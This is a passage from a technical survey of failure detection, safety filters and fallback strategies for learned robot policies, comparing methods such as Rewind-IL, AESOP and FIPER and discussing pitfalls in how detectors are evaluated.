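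While the robot works, the system compares its current features with those of every checkpoint. If the similarity to a checkpoint peaks and then does not improve for one second, the robot has probably passed that checkpoint, and the system records the joint positions commanded at the peak. The system raises an alarm when successive action chunks disagree, a test similar to the consistency score of VLA-FAIL. The robot then moves directly back to the recorded joint positions, discards its old plan and tries again.

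The researchers tested the system on a real two-armed robot, running each of six tasks 20 times per condition. In the disturbed runs, a person moved objects or reopened drawers until part of the task visibly failed. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Same checkpoints, alarms from FAIL-Detect | 74.2% | 67.5% |
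| Same alarms, rewinding only until the score is normal | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. A robot that reversed only until its score looked normal was still on the path that had led to the failure.

If each attempt had an independent two-in-three chance of success, one retry would raise the success rate from 67% to 89%. Rewind-IL reached only 80% in the undisturbed runs, so some failures probably went undetected, happened again or could not be undone. A retry helps most after a chance error or a disturbance. Zheng and colleagues also ran simulated tests but left out tasks that the policy could rarely complete even from a good start.

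Rewinding restores the robot's position, but it doesn't undo changes to objects, such as a spilled cup or a broken plate. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to check the state of the scene before a retry. The direct return also needs a clear path, which all the test tasks had. In a cluttered workspace, the robot could retrace its recent movements or use a motion planner.

### Avoiding actions with uncertain results

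A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that uses a world model to predict how each action will change the robot's situation *z*. An ordinary filter of this kind blocks actions that lead to failures the model has learned to recognise, but the model can be wrong about unfamiliar actions. In one simulation, a car drove towards an obstacle that no training run had entered, and the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place.

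The researchers therefore trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next situation. Their disagreement *u* is an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty. The filter treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right by using the safety margin

$$\ell(z,u) = \min\left\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-u)\right\}$$

which is negative if the model recognises a failure or if *u* exceeds the threshold ε. The constant κ sets the scale of the second term. The researchers choose ε by conformal prediction.

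A positive margin now does not mean that the robot can stay safe. A fast car may still be on the road but unable to stop before a wall. The filter therefore computes a value *V*, the smallest margin that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Apart from a discount factor,

$$V(z,u) = \min\left\{\ell(z,u),\; \max_a V(z',u')\right\}$$

where *z*′ and *u*′ follow from action *a*. Suppose one sequence of actions has margins of 2, 0.5 and 3, and another has margins of 2, 1 and 1. The second is safer because its smallest margin is 1 instead of 0.5. If the policy's proposed action leads to a value near or below zero, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

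The main simulated test had 1,000 starts. A robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Replaced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance across the ensemble | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

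The variance-based filter had the fewest failures but left far more runs unfinished. It is the better choice only if an unfinished run is less than a tenth as bad as a failure. In a real game of Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The uncertainty-aware filter prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures.

The filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. It can stop the robot from causing an unfamiliar situation, but it is much less protective if a person bumps the table. The fallback actions come from the same world model, which may be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

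### Keeping fallback paths open while a slower model decides

A fast detector can flag something unusual, but it may not be able to distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one. A large language model often can, but a drone may pass its last safe landing place before the answer arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a system called AESOP.

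AESOP's fast detector describes the camera image as a list of objects, converts the description into features with a small language model, and compares them with features from earlier flights. This takes about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer. After an alarm, AESOP sends the scene description to a large language model, which chooses whether the drone should continue or use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a nearby field.

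At every step, the planner computes a normal path and a path to each fallback. Let *u*ₖ⁽⁰⁾ be the *k*-th control command on the normal path and *u*ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ the *k*-th command on the path to fallback *i*. The planner requires

$$u_0^{(i)} = u_0^{(0)} \quad \text{and} \quad u_k^{(i)} = u_k^{(j)} \;\text{ for } k \le K$$

for all available fallbacks *i* and *j*, where *K* is the longest time that the language model may take, measured in steps. All the fallback paths share their first part, so the drone can begin the shared part after an alarm without knowing which fallback it will need. In practice, this usually makes the drone slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that it will reach the chosen landing area within a fixed time, provided that the answer arrives within *K* steps.

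In 500 simulated deliveries with a maximum delay of 1.5 seconds, AESOP reached the chosen area every time. A planner that kept fallback paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a path only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

These figures do not measure whether the language model chose correctly, but a separate test on written descriptions of flights did. GPT-4, a model from 2023, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. Delays on real hardware were longer than in the simulation, averaging 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4. The drone would travel about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4 if it kept flying at its average simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second. Newer models may answer faster, but the planner still needs a reliable upper limit on the delay and a default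 fallback in case the connection fails.

### Deciding before the robot moves

When an unfamiliar scene or instruction raises an alarm before the robot starts, there is time to examine it more closely. In *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026), a detector combines image and instruction features from a VLA's first observation and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three clusters of familiar examples. A small network then chooses whether the VLA should act, think or abstain.

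If the choice is to think, the VLA's vision-language model describes the scene and the steps of the task. The system adds this text to the instruction and recomputes the score. The robot acts if the detector now classifies the situation as familiar, and otherwise abstains. Thinking can clarify which object an instruction refers to, but it can't teach the robot a new movement.

The detector learned from successful runs as examples of when to act and from failed runs as examples of when to abstain. Its examples of when to think were artificial mixtures of features from successful and failed runs. The detector therefore selects thinking without evidence that it helps in a particular case.

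In simulation, the method raised successes in 720 runs from 268 to 291 for SmolVLA and from 369 to 417 for π0. Across both policies, the robot abstained 682 times, and 641 of those runs would otherwise have failed. On a real arm with unfamiliar distracting objects in the scene, successes rose from 11 to 15 of 30 runs. The robot abstained in 15 runs, 11 of which would otherwise have failed.

The check delays the first action by 0.5 seconds if the robot acts at once and by 1.6 seconds if it reasons first, but ending hopeless attempts early saves far more time. The system decides only once, so it needs a separate detector for objects that slip or people who interfere during the task. Abstaining leaves the task undone, and Izzo and colleagues do not test what should happen next.

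### Late alarms and handover

An intervention during a task can prevent a failure only if

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{handover}} + t_{\text{recovery}} < t_{\text{too late}}$$

The four terms are the time of the alarm, the delay before the person or fallback takes control, the time needed to correct the problem, and the moment after which nothing can prevent the failure. If a quarter of the 80 correct alarms in the earlier example came too late, the total cost would rise from 2,625 to 4,625, almost as much as intervening in every run.

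The timing of alarms can vary greatly between methods, as Lee and colleagues show in an example where a simulated robot plugs in a charger. Diff-DAgger called the expert after 9.1 seconds, when the charger began to slip, and the expert completed the task. ThriftyDAgger, which adds a learned estimate of risk to an ensemble, called after 14.7 seconds, when the robot had already dropped the charger. EnsembleDAgger did not call before the 25-second time limit.

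In these simulations, the experts were computer programs that took control immediately. A human operator may first have to look at the right screen, work out what has happened and pick up a controller. The robot needs a safe way to wait during that time. The planning method in AESOP could also help with this, if an engineer set *K* to the longest time that an operator might need.

One operator may also have to help several robots. If 20 robots each need help 5% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need help at once about 26% of the time. A change that affects the whole building, such as a lighting failure, could trigger alarms on all 20 together.

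False alarms also take up the operator's time and may make the operator more likely to dismiss real ones. If handling an alarm takes five minutes, the 125 alarms in the earlier example take more than ten hours, nearly four of them spent on false alarms. If a tired operator dismissed one alarm in five without checking it, about 16 more runs would fail. A threshold that looks best when every intervention costs 5 may therefore be too low for a busy operator. The experiments described here do not measure fatigue or human handover times, so an engineer has to measure both with the people who will handle the alarms.

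### Fallbacks that fail in the same conditions

Alarms mostly occur in unusual conditions, and these may affect the fallback as well as the policy. Strong wind can push a drone off its path and make landing harder. If poor lighting causes errors in a policy, it may also cause errors in a vision model used to find a safe place to put an object down.

The cost rule has to include this risk. If the robot still fails with probability *q* when it uses the fallback, intervening costs 5 + 100*q* on average. The robot should then intervene only if

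$$p > q + 0.05$$

With *q* = 20%, the probability of failure without the fallback has to exceed 25% for the fallback to be worth using. If the fallback failed at this 20% rate across the 125 alarms in the earlier example, 25 runs would fail and the total cost would rise from 2,625 to 5,125. Nine of those 25 runs would have succeeded without the false alarm.

An engineer should therefore test the fallback in the conditions likely to trigger it, starting each trial from the kind of awkward position in which alarms occur. As with the 59 successful runs used to set a threshold, 59 independent trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the fallback fails less than 5% of the time in those conditions.

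## Evaluating a detector before relying on it

Trials of a fallback show how well the robot copes after an alarm, but not how often the alarm is too late, false or missing. To measure that, an engineer has to run the whole system many times and record what happens.

The engineer first freezes the policy, detector, threshold and fallback, because a change partway through, such as retraining the policy, would mix results from two different systems. The robot then runs under ordinary conditions and under likely changes, such as a moved camera, a new object or a reworded instruction. It should run several times from each starting setup, because the same setup can lead to success on one run and failure on the next.

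The changes need to cause failures in some runs but not all. Mahato and Ren altered the colours in OpenVLA's camera images and recorded no failures in 100 runs, so they could not measure failure detection under that change. The result is surprising because the policy had failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

Runs used to train the detector or set its threshold can't also be used to test it. Mahato and Ren say a proper test of their own classifier would need new starting positions, several random seeds, separate tests on new tasks and new kinds of change, and failure times that someone has checked. Each run has to be kept whole when the data is split, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

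The same rule applies to choices such as the smoothing window. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) re-ran FIPER, the detector that combines random network distillation (RND) with action entropy, choosing its window and threshold type on half of the test runs and scoring it on the other half. This lowered FIPER's time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for early alarms, by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on one of the five tasks.

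The results should include the share of failures missed, the number of false alarms per successful run, the time between an alarm and the failure, and the success rate with and without the fallback. The number of runs also matters, because catching all of 20 independent failures gives 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 14% of failures.

### What counts as a correct alarm

If a detector raises an alarm about an unfamiliar image and the robot still succeeds, the alarm is correct for a novelty detector but false for a failure detector. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector should find a model's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model's output for it is wrong.

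A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. When researchers brightened photographs by a factor of 2, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected every brightened photograph and accepted every original would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. It would also accept the classifier's errors on the originals.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector with two networks on 27 datasets. It rejected every image from a changed or foreign dataset and accepted every ordinary one. Some datasets contained only objects the classifier had no label for, so all its answers there were wrong. Even in those tests, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share under changes such as blur, where it also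 rejected many correct answers. Comparisons between six real detectors also gave different results depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting OOD images or errors.

Novelty detection still has practical advantages. It needs no recorded failures and can raise an alarm before the robot moves. In the FIPER tests, RND also raised alarms during a run much earlier than the action-consistency score STAC. The drawback is false alarms, which RND raised in nearly half of the successful runs when Römer and colleagues tested it in changed conditions.

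These advantages are consistent with Guérin and colleagues' point that the same detectors can serve both purposes and only the test differs. An engineer can build a novelty detector from successful runs and still judge it by the failures it catches. For a robot, the outcome of the whole run is a better criterion than any single output, because the robot can recover from a poor action or fail because of one that looked reasonable.

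Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, measured the difference between anomalies and failures on real robots. Their dataset, BotFails, covers ten tasks such as making coffee and sorting screws. It labels failures, such as a spilled cup, separately from harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background.

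In a further test, a learned policy soldered parts with a real arm. When the researchers counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal frames that their detector accepted fell by 23 percentage points. They then added a vision-language model to judge whether each anomaly mattered. The combined system caught 85.8% of failure frames but raised false alarms on 25.2% of the others, so it would probably interrupt most runs.

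### Alarms that only measure elapsed time

In many tests, a successful run ends when the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues to a time limit. A timer that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps can then look like a good failure detector. Suppose 90% of successful runs but only 10% of failed ones have ended by step 100. An alarm at that step would catch 90% of failures and falsely flag 10% of successful runs.

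Li and colleagues show that the highest balanced accuracy a clock can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_{\tau}\left[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right]\right)$$

where *F*_S(τ) and *F*_F(τ) are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step τ. In the example, the result is 0.9. An engineer can compute this limit from the lengths of the runs before building any detector.

The limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 sets of recorded runs that the developers of FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE released. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, a clock calibrated with FIPER's own method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, while FIPER reached 0.71. On Sentinel's 20 real chair-pushing runs, the clock reached 0.90, versions of STAC 0.75 to 0.85, and GPT-4o 0.95.

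To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated runs with a fixed policy. Changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.965.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on LIBERO tasks. All 262 failures ran to the time limit, so the number of action chunks in a run separated failures from successes perfectly. A monitor that detected a lack of movement had an AUROC of 0.979 on complete runs but only 0.637 on the early part of each run.

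FIPER and STAC may still do more than count steps, but balanced accuracy on complete runs can't show that they do. One remedy is to compare only runs still in progress at the same step, where a clock always scores 0.5. At a quarter of the maximum length, STAC's balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.63 on ten simulated versions of the block-pushing task. It also helps to use a measure that penalises late alarms, such as time-weighted accuracy, on which the clock never did significantly better than FIPER.

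### Counting demonstrations as a baseline

A simple baseline can also match scores that run before the robot moves. Keller and colleagues compared their two kernel-variance heads, which measure how well the demonstrations cover an observation, with velocity-field disagreement (VFD) between two policies. They also included a score that used only the number of demonstrations *n* of each task:

$$u = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

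Averaged over two stages of training, this count had a rank correlation of 0.82 with task success, compared with 0.77 for the best uncertainty score, which came from the context head.

The count did so well because the policy had demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks at the first stage. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with success. Recognising missing demonstrations is useful when nobody has counted the relevant ones, as with a new scene. But the strong correlation doesn't show that a score can find the difficult starting conditions within a task.

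To examine that question, Keller and colleagues used their repeated runs from each start to divide the variance in outcomes into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{starts}} + \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *p* is the probability of success from a given start. The last term is the variation that remains when the robot repeats the same start. Suppose a task has two equally likely starts, with success rates of 90% and 50%. The total variance is 0.21, with 0.04 from the difference between starts and 0.17 from chance. Even a score that always ranks the second start as riskier would have an AUROC of only 0.74.

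Before the policy received any new demonstrations, differences between tasks explained 71% to 76% of the variance, and differences between starts within a task explained 3% to 7%. After ten rounds of randomly chosen demonstrations, differences between tasks explained 27% to 37%, and differences between starts explained 20% to 25%. The other 44% came from differences between repeated runs from the same start.

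Within tasks, the decoder head predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61, the context head with 0.57 and VFD with 0.55. The ordinary starts differed little and the outcomes were noisy, so these low values don't necessarily mean that the scores are poor. Keller and colleagues recommend reporting a demonstration count as a baseline and separate results within tasks, repeating each start, and adding changes known to affect success.

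### Changing one input at a time

In another experiment, Keller and colleagues made 17 controlled changes to the first observation of a run. They also built separate heads for the two cameras, the instruction and the robot's state. The table gives the AUROC for telling changed first observations from unchanged ones within a task. The last column shows which separate head responded most strongly.

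| Change | Context head | Decoder head | VFD | Best separate head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Instruction, 1.00 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Wrist camera, 1.00 |
| Light reduced to 40% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 | Wrist camera, 0.96 |
| Target moved by 10 cm | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 | Wrist camera, 0.92 |
| Mild noise in both images | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Wrist camera, 0.82 |
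| Reported position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Robot state, 1.00 |
| Average of all 17 changes | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 | – |

The average does not show that the context head missed the error in reported position and that the decoder head and VFD barely detected it. An operator could use separate heads to identify what to check, such as the wrist camera or the wording of an instruction.

The heads are less specific once the robot is moving. When the researchers switched to another task's instruction during a run, the instruction head stayed at chance because the new wording was familiar. The camera and state heads responded instead, because the robot began to behave differently. Over 12 changes made during runs, the average AUROC was 0.80 for the context head, 0.79 for the decoder head and 0.76 for VFD. All three scores barely detected a camera moved by 2 centimetres, with AUROCs of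 0.54 to 0.58.

A detected change is not necessarily harmful. The mild image noise, for example, caused no observed loss of success. In VLA-Scope, Zhu and colleagues therefore use separate models to detect a change and to predict failure.

### Handing uncertain starts to a stronger policy

An alarm before the robot moves is useful only if someone or something else can do better. Keller and colleagues used a stronger policy as a stand-in for human help. If the original policy succeeds from start *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the stronger one with probability *s*ᵢ, handing over changes the probability of success by *s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, which is negative where the original policy is better.

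They compared each uncertainty score with random choice and with the best choice in hindsight:

$$G = \frac{\int_0^1 \left[A(q)-A_{\text{random}}(q)\right]dq}{\int_0^1 \left[A_{\text{best}}(q)-A_{\text{random}}(q)\right]dq}$$

where *A*(*q*) is the overall success rate when the robot hands over the fraction *q* of starts with the highest scores. Random choice gives 0 and the best choice gives 1.

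When all the tasks were ranked together, *G* was 0.51 for the decoder head, 0.50 for the context head and 0.48 for VFD. Again, counting demonstrations did at least as well, at 0.52. Within tasks, the highest value after ten rounds was only 0.11, although the stronger policy succeeded in about 80% of runs and the original in about half.

The results were much better when the starts included changes that affected success. For this test, Keller and colleagues trained another original policy and a stronger policy that was trained on altered inputs as well. Without changes, both policies succeeded in 79% of runs. With the wrist image blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of runs and the original in none. With strongly paraphrased instructions, the stronger policy succeeded in 58% and the original in 13%. Within tasks, *G* rose to 0.46 for the decoder head and 0.40 for both the context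 head and VFD.

Handing over to the stronger policy did not help where the original policy still worked, as with mild noise, or where both policies degraded similarly, as with a moved camera. When an obstruction partly hid the target, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original. The stronger policy had been trained on the same kinds of change used in the test, so the result doesn't show how much it would help with a new kind of change.

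### Testing with the fallback running

In a silent test, the detector records alarms but the robot ignores them. Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a real robot this way, which let them score other detectors on the same runs. A silent test can't show whether acting on the alarms would help, so the engineer also needs runs with the fallback switched on. In the reel-packing trials by Ajith and colleagues, the robot recovered from 13 of the 15 failures that RoboMonitor detected and completed 35 of the 40 trials.

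Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared fallbacks in simulation by saving the state of the robot and policy throughout each run, then restarting from the same moment with different responses. They examined 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Only 14 of these runs contained a moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it continued.

In a scripted recovery, the arm stopped, put down anything it was holding and drew back before the policy resumed. With this fallback, 33 runs had a moment when recovery was still possible. The last such moment came at a median of step 64 of 220, but the lack-of-movement monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average. The engineer should therefore measure warning time against the last moment when the fallback can work, not against the end of the run. The recovery can also do harm. With a deliberately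 weakened policy, it reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 of 87 to 41.

Another fallback is to stop and start again. This pays only if stopping failures early saves more than interrupting successes costs. The highest false-alarm rate at which it breaks even is

$$f^* = \frac{p\,d\,S}{(1-p)\,F}$$

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures detected, *S* is the average saving per detected failure and *F* is the average cost of a false alarm. For the lack-of-movement monitor, *p* was 13.7% and *d* was 87.9%. With the cost of one reset as the unit, *S* was 0.09 and *F* was 1.24, so the break-even rate was about 1%. The researchers had set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the actual rate in the test was 7.25%. Acting on the alarms therefore cost more than ignoring them.

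They also compared this cost test with five conventional measures of accuracy and timing, including AUCPDT, which Seligmann and colleagues designed to give earlier alarms higher scores. The five measures were applied to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor. But stopping after an alarm did not cost clearly less than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations.

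This result depends heavily on the losses assigned to failures and interventions. The simulated failures wasted time but broke nothing. With the losses assumed in the previous section, 100 for a failure and 5 for an intervention, the break-even rate would exceed 100%, so the monitor would be worth using even if it raised an alarm in every successful run. Failures also have to be common enough for a monitor to help. When the researchers weakened the policy so that it failed more often, a monitor based on SAFE reduced losses in three of six tests.

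### Tests on real robots

Good results in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that every monitor it tested perfectly separated failures from successes on one group of simulated LIBERO tasks. On two tasks with a physical robot, one type of monitor reached AUROCs of only 0.70 and 0.60. An averaged version reached 0.84, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00.

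The small number of physical tests, with only 8 successes and 11 or 14 failures per task, didn't explain the gap. When the researchers reduced the simulated data to the same size, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. The main difference was how long the recordings continued after a failure began. Simulated failures ran to the step limit, so about 65% of their frames came after the failure had begun. An operator stopped the real robot early, which left only about two seconds of such frames. A detector can therefore do well in simulation by recognising failures that have already happened.

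Detection results on BotFails are similarly modest. The best novelty score that Rolland and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.71 for finding anomalous frames, compared with 0.65 for logpZO and 0.50 for an autoencoder. A person controlled the robot in these recordings, so they can't be used to test scores such as STAC that need a policy's predicted actions.

*FailBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can judge if a robot's attempt succeeded. It collects 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, including learned-policy runs, human-controlled runs and staged failures. It points out that many earlier benchmarks each cover one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. FailBench can help an engineer choose an automatic judge for large numbers of test runs, but it doesn't measure how early a detector would have raised an alarm.
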